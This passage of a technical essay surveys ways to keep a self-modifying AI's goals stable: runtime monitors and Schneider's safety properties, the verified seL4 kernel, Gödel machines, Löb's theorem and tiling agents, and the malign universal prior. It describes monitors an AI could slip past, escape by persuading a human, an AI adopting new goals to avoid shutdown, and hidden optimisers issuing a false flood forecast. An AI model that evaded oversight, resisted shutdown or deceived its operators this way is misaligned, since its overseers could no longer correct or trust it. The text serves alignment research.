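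So the fragments have to be safe in combination, as the 2013 critic insisted, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A thousand fragments make about half a million pairs and 166 million groups of three. The same problem arises in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* with rules for confining an oracle. Such a rule needs a definition of the oracle, which would presumably have to include any group of subprograms that together behave like the oracle.

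Giving the AI a weaker programming language would not prevent this, because optimisers don't need a Turing-complete language. Finding the best of 50 routes takes 49 comparisons, and any language in which an AI could usefully think would allow that. Expressive power can also appear where nobody intended it. A participant in the thread mentioned attacks in which the intruder builds a Turing-complete language out of fragments of a standard software library. Careful designers can avoid such accidents, and there are languages in which every program is guaranteed to stop, but even these could still allow simple optimisers.

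A commenter under *Superintelligence 13* proposed going further by keeping the AI ignorant of programming. A monitoring system would remove every line of code from the AI's inputs and disrupt anything resembling code in its memory. Another commenter replied that this might be impossible, because the ability to analyse structure is probably part of general intelligence. The first commenter accepted that the restricted AI would be of limited use, but thought it a safe place to start.

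Filtering would be easier if each new procedure came with a proof, because the filter would only have to check the proof. But somebody would first have to write down what the proof should establish.

### What a monitor can enforce

The defenders also replied that sandboxes already work. A sandbox runs untrusted code without letting it affect anything else on the machine. The critic had compared protecting the AI's store to making a secure browser, and claimed that nobody had come close to solving even this easier problem without constant patches. Another participant had the impression that people had built perfect sandboxes many times. A third said that there are different kinds of escape, and that no program written in Java, a language with a well-known sandbox, had ever convinced a human to edit the file that sets its permissions, though that could be a good way out.

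Computer scientists have worked out exactly what some sandboxes can and can't do. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that monitor a program step by step as it runs and stop it when it is about to break a rule. These include firewalls and most of the protections in operating systems and hardware.

A mechanism of this kind sees only the run in progress. It has no information about what the program would have done in other circumstances, so it can enforce a rule only if the rule has the form

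$$P(S) \iff \text{every run } \sigma \text{ in } S \text{ passes the test } \hat{p}(\sigma)$$

where $S$ is the set of all runs that the program could produce, and $\hat{p}$ is a test that looks at one run at a time. The mechanism can't see the future either. If a run has failed the test so far, nothing that happens later may redeem it, and a run that fails must do so after finitely many steps. Rules that meet all these conditions are called safety properties. Each of them specifies some bad thing that must never happen.

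Schneider gives the example of a rule, meant to prevent leaks, that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs only two states. It starts in one that permits everything and switches to the other when the program reads a file. The second state doesn't permit sending, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send a message.

"Never write to this address" is an even simpler rule of the same type. The monitor needs to detect only one kind of step, and it can identify a violation from the step alone. A monitor can therefore enforce the lock on a utility function, however the rest of the AI changes.

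Rules about information flow are different because whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have sent if the secret had been something else, and a single run doesn't show that. Schneider concludes that no monitor in this class can enforce such a rule exactly.

The rule "Never pursue another goal" has the same difficulty. If heavy rain were about to burst the dam, a program whose goal is to supply households would open the gates to save it, and so would a program whose goal is to generate electricity for years to come. Their records for that day would be identical, though the programs would act differently in a dry month, which the monitor hasn't observed. A monitor that also watched the program's internal calculations would have more evidence, but it would need a test for which calculations amount to pursuing electricity generation, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can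 answer questions of this sort correctly for every program.

The designer could forbid the AI from emptying the reservoir in a dry month. A monitor can enforce that rule because it bans an action. But she has to think of the action beforehand, and the ban leaves open every other way of serving the wrong goal.

Schneider's result doesn't cover compilers and theorem provers, which analyse a program's text to learn about all its possible runs, and he left open how much power this adds. Later researchers proved that a monitor that can also insert and suppress actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Others separated the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. This matters for a boxed AI because a monitor can block a message but can't control what a person does after reading one.

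### A kernel with a proof

The best evidence of what a theorem prover can add comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Klein et al. (2009) proved that its code always behaves as its specification requires, and a computer checked the proof. It follows that the kernel will never crash or perform an unsafe operation.

The proof took a lot of work for a small program. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, but not the assembly code or the code that starts the machine. It ran to 200,000 lines, about 27 for every line of code it covered. Designing, documenting, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including a good deal of new research.

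The group has since extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs and to high-level security properties, according to Trustworthy Systems' *L4.Verified* page. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) reported that they had kept the proof up to date as the kernel's requirements, design and code changed over almost a decade.

So the participant who believed in perfect sandboxes had a point, at least about the software that enforces them. But few sandboxes come with a proof like this one, and containment around tests of AI systems failed several times in 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed.

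For a goal lock, the most useful feature of such a proof is that it holds for any program running on the kernel. The kernel could stop a nested optimiser from overwriting the utility function even if nobody had noticed the optimiser. But because the proof applies equally to every program, it doesn't show what a particular program is trying to achieve.

If the same sort of thing can be proved about the AI's self-written procedures, a capable AI could write the proofs itself. A computer checks them, so it doesn't matter who writes them. If people had to write them at the rate of the seL4 project, an AI that wrote 8,700 lines of code a day would keep about 9,000 people busy.

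The specification is the harder part. A kernel's designers can describe what should happen when a program requests more memory or sends a message to another program. It is much less clear how to specify that "this procedure pursues no goal except the host's", particularly when the procedure is supposed to pursue a subgoal. The stair designer should pursue good stairs, so the specification would have to define how much weight it may give them and when the kitchen should take priority.

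### Enforcing a stricter rule

A monitor that can't enforce the rule a designer wants may be able to enforce a stricter rule that implies it. Schneider notes that mechanisms against leaks work this way. For example, banning a program from sending anything after it reads a file prevents it from leaking the file in a later message, but also blocks every harmless message it would have sent after the read.

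The house-building AI could treat its stair designer similarly. The sub-program would have no network access and two seconds to finish. It could return only a list of step heights and depths within the legal range, and fixed code would reject any staircase that didn't fit the space set aside for it. A stair designer with peculiar goals might waste some timber, but it couldn't extend the stairs into the kitchen.

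The time limit turns an unenforceable rule into an enforceable one. "The sub-program must finish within two seconds" is a safety property, but "the sub-program must finish eventually" is not, because a program that is still running might always finish later. Schneider makes the same point about access to shared resources, where a maximum waiting time can be enforced but a ban on endless waiting can't.

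To guarantee that the arrangement is safe, someone would have to prove that no program can evade the checks and that every staircase the checks let through is acceptable. This proof would not involve goals, so it would cover every stair designer the AI might write.

That is feasible for stairs because the permitted outputs are simple. It becomes harder as the AI hands over larger tasks. A procedure that manages the whole building project has to spend money, sign contracts and choose between plans that are too complicated for fixed code to assess. The designer can keep adding restrictions, and by Schneider's analysis monitors combine well, so each new rule leaves the earlier ones in force. But every rule that is stricter than necessary also stops some useful work, and the strictest possible rule forbids every run of the program.

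## A program that may rewrite itself only after a proof

Another kind of goal lock leaves all of an AI's software open to change but requires a proof before each change. Schmidhuber (2003) described such a design in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine may replace any of its code, including its utility function, once it has proved that the replacement serves its current utility function. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how a formal system can express statements about itself.

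### How the machine works

Suppose the reservoir AI is a Gödel machine. It starts with two programs. A problem solver manages the water while a proof searcher looks for improvements. The problem solver can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one.

The proof searcher starts from axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Some describe the hardware, such as how each instruction changes the memory. Others specify the resources that computations and actions use, which inputs count as rewards, and how the environment might respond, for example which patterns of rainfall are possible. The axioms also include the utility function, the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, and the machine's own starting code. The code can include an axiom describing itself because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

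The search for an improvement goes as follows:

1. The machine runs a small program called a proof technique, which writes a proof line by line and proposes some new code. The technique can add a line only if it is an axiom, follows from earlier lines by a valid rule, or records what the machine has just read from its own memory.
2. A checking instruction compares the last line of the proof with a fixed pattern, called the target theorem.
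3. If the line fits the pattern and there is still time to act on it, the machine sets a "switch bit" to 1 and hands control to the new code.
4. The new code may then rewrite everything except a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

The target theorem has the form

$$u\big[s(t_1),\ \text{switch bit} = 1,\ Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1),\ \text{switch bit} = 0,\ Env(t_1)\big]$$

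Here $s(t_1)$ is the content of the machine's memory at a time $t_1$ in the near future, $Env(t_1)$ is the state of the environment, and $u$ is the current utility function, usually the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life. The left side is the value of switching to the new code at $t_1$, and the right side is the value of keeping the old code, which would continue the search for something better.

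The searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to their prior probability, and short techniques get more time than long ones. In phase $i$ it runs every technique $w$ whose probability $P(w)$ is at least $2^{-i}$, for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps. A technique with probability 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and about a million in phase 23.

Schmidhuber proved that this search is as fast as the best technique, up to a constant factor of about $1/P(w)$, which can be enormous. If there are ten possible instructions, a technique 20 instructions long has probability $P(w) = 10^{-20}$. Even if it needs only 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search could take around $10^{23}$ steps, or three million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can also improve its proof searcher, and so remove such delays, if it finds a proof that doing so is worthwhile.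 But it has to find that first proof with the slow searcher.

### What the optimality theorem covers

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that switching now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. This follows because the right side of the target theorem includes the value of every rewrite the old code might find later. A rewrite that offered a small gain now but ruled out a larger one later would therefore not satisfy the theorem. For the same reason, the machine must account for all the further rewrites that a first one would lead to.

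"Globally optimal" means only that making the rewrite is better than waiting. The machine might never find a proof, and would then run its original problem solver forever. It has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful within its limits of time and memory, and Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and utility functions no target theorem is provable. He thinks these limits should not worry us, since humans can't do much either where no proof exists. But humans often adopt improvements on evidence that falls short of proof. A later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, does the same by testing its rewrites.

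The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't contradict each other. If they did, the machine could prove that any rewrite was useful. But consistency doesn't guarantee that the conclusions are true. An axiom stating that the valley never has two dry years in a row is consistent, but a machine that relied on it could prove that emptying the reservoir every autumn is safe.

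Schmidhuber allows the machine to change its utility function, which was locked in ring 0, if the new one is provably better according to the old one. This excludes a "bogus" function that gives huge rewards for nothing, for the same reason that Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent wouldn't use the bug in its chess program. But it allows the bargain in which an AI adopts kinder goals to avoid being switched off, if the AI can prove that this serves its present goal.

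The machine can even remove the requirement for proof. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where repeating one simple action as fast as possible earns the highest reward. The machine may then delete its proof searcher because searching for proofs wastes time.

He also offers a relaxed version of the target theorem, with $\geq$ in place of $>$, so that the machine may make any change that provably does no harm. His example is a machine with an empty fridge half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that setting off now is better than staying hungry. The relaxed rule weakens goal stability, because "no harm" means no harm to $u$. If two ways of running the dam supplied the same number of households, the reservoir AI could adopt new code that always chose the one generating more electricity. It would then have a second goal that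 only mattered in ties.

### Why high confidence may not be enough

In the 2013 thread, Yudkowsky argued against settling for an AI that is merely very sure each change is safe. If each self-modification carries an independent chance of distorting the goal system, he wrote, then over a billion modifications the total chance of failure approaches 1. The distortion would also tend to last, since an AI with a distorted goal has no reason to restore the old one.

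For $N$ changes, each with an independent failure chance $p$, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

| Chance of failure per change | Chance of at least one failure in a billion changes |
|---|---|
| One in a million | All but certain |
| One in a billion | 63% |
| One in a hundred billion | 1% |

In the first row, the chance that every change succeeds is about $e^{-1000}$, or one in $10^{434}$. At the same failure rate, an AI that changed itself once a second would have a 50% chance of failing within eight days. To keep the total chance of failure near 1%, the designer needs a failure rate of about one in a hundred billion changes. Testing could not establish a rate that low for changes that differ from one another.

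The calculation assumes that the changes fail independently. Suppose instead that they all share one possible flaw, such as a mistake in the method for checking them, which either spoils the first change or never matters. The total risk is then one in a million, however many changes follow. In general the total lies between $p$ and $Np$, so a risk of one in a hundred billion per change keeps it below 1% whether or not the failures are independent.

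The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same for every change. An AI that gets better at checking its own work might face a smaller risk each time. If the first change had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure and each later change had half the chance of the one before, the total chance of failure would stay below 0.2% however many changes the AI made. Improvement isn't enough unless the chances shrink fast enough for their sum to stay small.

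The number of changes is also open to question. In a related argument about human minds that could edit themselves, one participant expected that anyone who thought hard about the confidence required would not make a billion edits.

Proof is attractive because the risk doesn't build up with each rewrite. If there is a 5% chance that the axioms are wrong, a billion correct proofs from those axioms all share that same 5%. Yudkowsky thought such an approach was possible because self-modification begins inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable. He didn't claim that it would be 100% safe. He objected to people accepting a rough method that they gave, say, a 40% chance of working, because he thought they would never examine it closely enough to discover that its real chance was close to zero.

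Proofs can still fail. A cryptography researcher in the thread recalled a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it. A computer can check every line of a proof, but another participant pointed out that a flipped bit in memory could change the goal even if the software were perfect. Such hardware faults are closer to independent than reasoning mistakes are, so they could bring back the risk that the proofs were meant to remove. Schmidhuber accepts that on real hardware a theorem is true only with some probability.

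### Löb's theorem

A self-rewriting machine has to judge a successor that will also act on proofs, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this difficult.

Let $T$ be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let $\Box P$ stand for "$T$ proves $P$". One would like $T$ to be able to prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ for every statement $P$, which would mean that whatever $T$ proves is true. Löb showed that $T$ can prove this for a particular $P$ only if it can already prove $P$ itself:

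$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P$$

The argument uses a statement $S$ that refers to itself. Gödel's methods provide an $S$ equivalent to "if $T$ proves $S$, then $P$".

1. If $T$ proves $S$, it also proves "if $T$ proves $S$, then $P$". It can also confirm that it has proved $S$, so it proves $P$.
2. $T$ can carry out that reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box S \rightarrow \Box P$.
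3. By assumption $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$. Together with the previous step this gives $\Box S \rightarrow P$.
4. But $\Box S \rightarrow P$ is equivalent to $S$, so $T$ has proved $S$. By the first step, it proves $P$.

If $P$ is the false statement $0=1$, then $\Box P \rightarrow P$ means that $T$ is consistent. A system that proved its own consistency would therefore also prove $0=1$, so no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, as Gödel showed.

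Limits on memory and speed don't remove the difficulty. A version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with bounded resources as well.

### Trusting a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied what this means for an AI that builds its own successors. They call an agent "tiling" if it will approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

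Suppose the first version of the reservoir AI opens a gate only if $T$ proves that this will keep the town supplied. It considers building a second version with the same rule and a better planner. It can't list every gate the second version will open, because the better planner will find plans that the first version hasn't found. It can prove only that each of those actions will come with a proof in $T$. To conclude that the actions will be safe, it also needs to prove that if $T$ proves an action safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe.

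The first version can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An AI that uses $T_{100}$ can approve a successor that uses $T_{99}$, which can approve one that uses $T_{98}$. The hundredth successor uses $T_0$ and cannot approve another in this way.

A designer could start with $T_{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, and managing a reservoir might never require the strength that each generation gives up. Still, it would be odd if an AI had to weaken its mathematics whenever it improved its planner. One defender of the paper explained that its core idea was to prevent self-modification from forcing such drastic changes to the mathematics an AI accepts or, worse, to its goals.

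The obstacle affects which proofs the Gödel machine can find. Schmidhuber's theorem still holds for any rewrite that passes the test. But if a rewrite keeps an equally powerful proof searcher, the machine may have to prove that the new version's future decisions will be good, and those decisions will depend on proofs nobody has seen yet. Simpler rewrites may avoid this problem. If a new subroutine gives the same answers as the old one in half the time, the machine can compare the two without relying on what either version will later prove.

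Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that some technical devices get round the obstacle in some settings. In one, called parametric polymorphism, every generation uses the same axioms, which contain an unspecified whole number $\kappa$. The first version has to prove that its plan is safe for $\kappa$ steps. When the second version proves that an action is safe for $\kappa$ steps, the axioms let the first version conclude only that it is safe for $\kappa-1$, which is enough because building the second version took one step. So nobody has to choose a starting number that will eventually run out. But they thought the underlying puzzle was only partly solved, and their extension to uncertain environments was very crude.

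A participant in a discussion of the paper suggested a simpler solution. The first version needs to prove only that the second will act on proofs in $T$ and will build only successors that obey the same rule. Löb's theorem doesn't block this proof, which is about how the successor's code works and not about whether $T$ is right. The designers, who can believe in $T$ without proving it sound, would then conclude that the whole line of successors is safe. This works as long as the AI never improves its basic logic, and the participant asked whether that was too great a limitation. For a reservoir it probably isn't, but the designers have gone back to locking a part of the AI, its standard of proof.

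### Trust without certainty

People rely on calculators and rules of thumb because these have worked so far, without first proving that everything a calculator displays is true. An AI that reasoned with probabilities could perhaps trust its successor in the same way.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) develops a theory of such reasoning for mathematical statements. A logical inductor gives each statement a probability before anyone has proved or refuted it. For instance, it might give 10% to the claim that some distant digit of $\pi$ is a 7. It revises these probabilities as it finds more proofs and computes for longer. The defining requirement is that if the probabilities are treated as market prices, no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

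An inductor of this kind has a form of trust in its own future beliefs. Roughly,

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \,\big|\, \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

So if the inductor supposes that it will later give the statement $\phi$ a probability above 90%, it now gives $\phi$ a probability of at least about 90%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, adds that the inductor has only limited-precision access to its later beliefs, so it can't make its trust depend on whether a future probability falls just above or just below a threshold.

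This gets past the obstacle for beliefs, but a self-modifying AI needs more. The guarantee covers the same algorithm after it has run for longer, whereas a rewrite may install a different one. It also holds in the long run, with no limit on how wrong the inductor may be when it makes a particular change. And a logical inductor has no goals, so somebody would have to add a rule for choosing actions and prove that the rule survives rewriting too. Garrabrant and colleagues called self-trust a subtle subject that deserved its own paper. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists a June 2018 post entitled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

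Work on the problem has continued on a small scale. In November 2024 Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, described it in *Seeking Collaborators* as the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another. He had no funding for the project. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong had not shown that such agents do preserve their properties. The paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility and use updateless decision theory, which means they follow the policy that looked best before they made any observations.

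One of these results, as the follow-up paper *Tiling Without Omniscience* restates it, is that such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself to the best action that doesn't. The agent can still modify itself when the two are equally good, as the relaxed Gödel machine can. The follow-up also tries to drop the assumption that the agent is omniscient. Without omniscience, an agent that must still reach the best possible outcome overall has to explore its environment. This could be awkward for a self-modifying AI, since a realistic agent may have reason to remove its tendency to explore.

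### Keeping the outer structure fixed

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a compromise before most of this work. In *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), he calls an AI steadfast if it pursues the same goals over a long period, and treats whether those goals are good as a separate question. He considered the Gödel machine obviously infeasible. His own design would keep a few basic parts of the AI fixed and let the rest change through whatever search methods work in practice.

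A goal evaluator outside the AI scores possible futures by how well they fulfil the goal. Goertzel took the title from a friend's joke that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to keep reminding it of its original goals. Inside the AI, a fixed "metaprogram" manages three replaceable parts:

- The predictor estimates what would happen if the AI ran a given program. A hard-wired tester checks how well it would have predicted past events.
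- The searcher looks through possible programs for good ones.
- The operating program controls what the AI does. The metaprogram picks the one most likely to achieve the goal, according to the predictor and the evaluator.

The goal also includes keeping this arrangement in place. Goertzel conjectured that one could prove the AI would keep its architecture and continue to pursue its goal if the evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. He had completed part of a proof but published only the conjecture.

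The proposal is more practical than the Gödel machine in one important way, since one proof about the fixed parts would cover every later change to the others, while the Gödel machine needs a proof for each new program. The fixed metaprogram also doesn't have to prove that its successors' reasoning is sound, so Löb's theorem is less of an obstacle. In a 2024 discussion of tiling agents, a commenter preferred similar research, with a fixed upper level in the learning algorithm and a powerful AI underneath it.

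Goertzel thought the evaluator was the harder problem. Somebody has to update the evaluator's account of the goal as the world changes while preserving the spirit of the original, and that spirit is subjective. If the evaluator has the same architecture as the AI, it needs its own evaluator, and the series has to end with something built differently, such as a human.

Goertzel's two stated assumptions also don't cover the predictor. The tester compares predictions with the past, so a predictor could pass every test and still be wrong about actions the AI has never tried, like the rewritten world model at the reservoir. The searcher adds a further risk because it looks through a wide range of programs for whichever one seems to achieve the goal, and Demski and Garrabrant expect nested optimisers to appear in that kind of search. Without any change to Goertzel's architecture, the searcher could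 select an operating program whose goal was to generate electricity, but which supplied the town in every case the predictor considered.

### Learning that doesn't count as a rewrite

The Gödel machine has a similar gap. It needs a proof before it switches to new code, but not to keep running its current code. Its first problem solver may be an ordinary learning algorithm, which changes its behaviour by changing stored data. Schmidhuber mentions one that regularly saves memories of past events. Another might adjust a table of numbers after each day at the dam, or save useful procedures and look them up later. These changes don't count as new code under the proof requirement, so the machine can make them all year without a proof.

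The data can still come to contain a second goal, as the critic in the 2013 thread feared. If the machine's fixed code runs whatever procedures it finds in its data, a new procedure can change its behaviour as much as a new program would, without the AI having to declare a rewrite.

A designer could count every change to the store as a rewrite. The AI would then need a proof before it learned anything, even that the valley had been drier than expected this spring. Or she could require one proof in advance that the learning algorithm will serve the goal whatever it stores. That proof would have to cover every procedure the store could hold, and there are general limits on what can be proved about arbitrary programs.

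The original problem solver doesn't need a proof either, and the machine compares every proposed rewrite with it. Suppose the reservoir AI's learning algorithm has come to favour electricity. The proof searcher still uses the right utility function and may eventually find a replacement that is provably better for the households, but the learned procedures control the dam until it does.

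## A predictor that searches through all programs

A nested optimiser can also appear in a system that never modifies itself. One example would be a predictor whose code, objective and way of learning are permanently fixed. It reads a record and predicts the next item, treating every possible program as a potential explanation of the record. These include programs that contain optimisers.

### Solomonoff induction

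Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, is an idealised method of this kind. Every program that outputs a string of bits counts as a hypothesis, and a program $n$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights are an example of a universal prior, which Yudkowsky (2016), in *Universal prior*, defines as one that gives every thinkable hypothesis a positive probability. The predictor runs all the programs, drops any whose output contradicts the record, and lets the survivors vote by weight:

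$$P(\text{next bit is }1) = \frac{\text{total weight of surviving programs that output 1 next}}{\text{total weight of surviving programs}}$$

Suppose there are only three programs, with invented lengths:

| Program | Output | Length | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 00000000… | 6 bits | 1/64 |
| Alternate | 01010101… | 10 bits | 1/1,024 |
| Alternate for six bits, then always 0 | 01010100… | 14 bits | 1/16,384 |

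At the start, "always 0" has 94% of the weight. If the record begins 01, the predictor drops that program. The other two programs agree on the first seven bits, so a record of 0101010 fits both. The predictor then gives a probability of 16/17, or 94%, that the eighth bit is 1, only because the program that stops alternating is four bits longer.

Nobody can run the full method, because the list of programs is infinite and no algorithm can tell in general whether a program that has output nothing for a while will ever output another bit. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, counts this as one of two well-known problems. The other is that a program's length depends on the programming language, although predictors that use different languages converge as data accumulate.

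A goal lock could hardly be more complete than it is here. Only the record and the weights of the programs ever change.

### How agents could get into the predictions

In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that intelligent agents might control much of this predictor's output. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A short program can specify simple laws of physics and run them for a very long time. In some of the resulting worlds, intelligent life evolves.
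2. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple. They infer that anyone elsewhere who uses a universal prior is, in effect, simulating them.
3. They work out what records such predictors receive, choose one, and reproduce it somewhere in their world where a short program could read it off.
4. While the copy matches the real record, the program that contains them survives and its share of the weight grows.
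5. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they write something false that serves their own ends.

Suppose the town's engineers feed the gauge readings from their reservoir to such a predictor. A program of this kind could forecast the water level correctly for years and then forecast a flood that isn't coming, so that the engineers empty the reservoir. The predictor would drop the program the next day, after the engineers had already emptied the reservoir.

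Christiano thought it plausible that such programs start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the relevant weight. That is a very large share under a prior in which 40 extra bits reduce a program's weight by a factor of about a trillion. Xu (2020) later expanded the argument and added examples in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

Yudkowsky's term "optimization daemons" covers a broader class of cases. *Optimization daemons*, on the technical explanation site Arbital, applies it to any optimiser that results from heavy optimisation pressure on another system. Its main example is evolution, as it is for Demski and Garrabrant. LessWrong's *Optimization daemons* dates the Arbital page to "probably" 2016, about the time of Christiano's post, and traces a similar idea to Wei Dai on an earlier mailing list. Christiano's agents are unusual daemons because they are on the predictor's list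 from the start. The predictor doesn't shape them, and only raises or lowers their weight in response to the data.

The 2013 critic had to assume that the AI's store of procedures would contain a nested optimiser. A predictor that searches through all programs will certainly include one in its search, and the dispute is about whether that optimiser has enough weight to affect a prediction.

### Whether the programs are short enough

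The ordinary explanation of the gauge readings is not especially short. It has to specify the laws of our world and then pick out one gauge from everything in it. Christiano saw room for a competitor, because agents who copy only records that matter to somebody's decisions have fewer to choose from. Some invented numbers show how this could work:

| Explanation | What the program has to specify | Total |
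|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Laws of our world (100 bits), which gauge (300) | 400 bits |
| Agents | Laws of their world (50), where to read their output (50), which important record they copy (200) | 300 bits |
| Direct choice | What makes a record important ($k$), which important record it is (200) | $200 + k$ bits |

If only the first two explanations existed, the agents would start with $2^{100}$ times the weight of the ordinary one. Cohen and Hutter propose the direct choice in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that a program could itself draw a record from whatever distribution the agents use, with no agents in it to insert a false prediction. They think this is much simpler. With the numbers above, the direct choice has the most weight if $k$ is below 100.

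Christiano had anticipated a competitor of this sort but doubted that it would be short, because describing a prior inside its own programming language tends to take more bits than describing a simple universe. So the main question is whether defining an "important record" takes less code than defining a world whose inhabitants work out the definition for themselves, and nobody has measured either length.

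Cohen and Hutter add that if the agents were the simplest explanation of the data, we should believe the same about our own lives. Matolcsi (2024) develops a version of this idea in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. Simulations of pivotal decisions might outnumber the real decisions by millions to one, so someone facing such a decision could conclude that they are probably in a simulation whose makers will intervene afterwards. A predictor that reasoned this way could be manipulated even if it did not use a universal prior. The argument then depends on whether anyone would run the simulations.

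### Whether the agents could find the output and the moment

Michael Cohen made a different objection in his *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021). A program is usually pictured here as a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that calculates on work tapes and writes its results on a separate output tape. The agents live on the work tapes and cannot tell from there what the machine writes on the output tape. Cohen considered a machine with ten internal states and 80 output instructions, each of which could be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". That leaves $3^{80}$ possibilities, about $10^{38}$, and the agents could not narrow them down however intelligent they were.

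Christiano replied in the comments that the agents only have to do better than the competition, since an output rule is also unlikely to happen to read one particular camera on Earth. The agents could write their message in many conspicuous places, such as the most energetic events in their universe, the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter, or a quadrillion cameras. He thought a simple output rule was far more likely to read one of these than to read any given camera on Earth.

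Cohen also doubted that the agents would have a motive to try. They would never learn whether their scheme had worked, and a sensible civilisation doesn't devote many resources to a guess it can't check. Christiano thought the attempt might need few resources. Even if a civilisation has just a 1% chance of making the attempt, the explanation gets only about seven bits longer. Cohen answered that adding a few bits at every step to override sensible behaviour means the agents' intelligence contributes little.

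Cohen's count shows that the agents have to guess. But the ordinary explanation also has to specify its output rule, which adds to its length, so Christiano is right that the comparison between the two explanations is what matters, though neither he nor Cohen calculated it.

Timing is less of an obstacle. If the agents choose a record by simulating the people who use it, they also know when those people make their big decision. But a false prediction gets their program dropped, so they have only one chance. Cohen expected most of the inhabitants to oppose an act that could end the simulation of their world.

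### Whether the argument survives limited computing power

Solomonoff induction runs every program for as long as it takes, and no real predictor can simulate a universe until life evolves. A designer could penalise slow programs by adding the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Simulating a world for $10^{40}$ steps would then add 133 bits, more than enough to cancel the agents' advantage in the table. But the ordinary explanation would receive a similar penalty if it simulated our own world from the beginning. And a short program that plans towards a goal directly, without simulating a universe, would receive a very small penalty.

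For the manipulation to work, the agents must also predict the predictor well enough to control it, using much less computation than it takes to run the predictor. The blogger nostalgebraist questioned the whole argument in 2024, and the discussion in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* was partly about this requirement. One commenter thought such gaps in computation were common and unremarkable, since different algorithms for the same problem vary hugely in efficiency.

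In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) began to take the argument more seriously, though he kept many reservations. His reason was that Solomonoff induction has no built-in expectation that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, and an attacker might exploit a mistaken assumption of that kind. A commenter on the post expected the argument to fail once somebody tried to formalise it, and noted that a real robot could use only an approximation of Solomonoff induction, to which the argument might not apply. The argument is better evidence about the ideal predictor than about any machine people are likely to build.

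### An imitator that asks for help

Proofs about nested optimisers are rare. In 2021 Abram Demski described most work on the subject as informal or semi-formal in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. The main positive result for a predictor with a very broad class of hypotheses comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their system imitates a human demonstrator, and each hypothesis is a model of how she chooses her actions. Suppose she is the engineer who runs the dam. At each decision the imitator does the following:

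1. It weighs the hypotheses by their prior weight and by how well they predicted the choices the engineer made herself.
2. It keeps a leading group. A hypothesis belongs if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and weights of 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1%, the group contains the top two.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns.
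4. It picks an action with those probabilities. They add up to less than 1 when the hypotheses disagree, and with the remaining probability it asks the engineer to choose.

Suppose hypothesis A is the true model of the engineer and hypothesis B contains an optimiser that wants the reservoir empty:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the water | 70% | 50% | 50% |
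| Release half | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Release everything | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Ask the engineer | | | 30% |

B can make the imitator ask more often, but can't make it empty the reservoir while A is in the leading group. Cohen and colleagues proved that a true model with prior weight $w$ stays in the group forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. With $w = 1/1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 1/100{,}000$, this probability is at least 99%.

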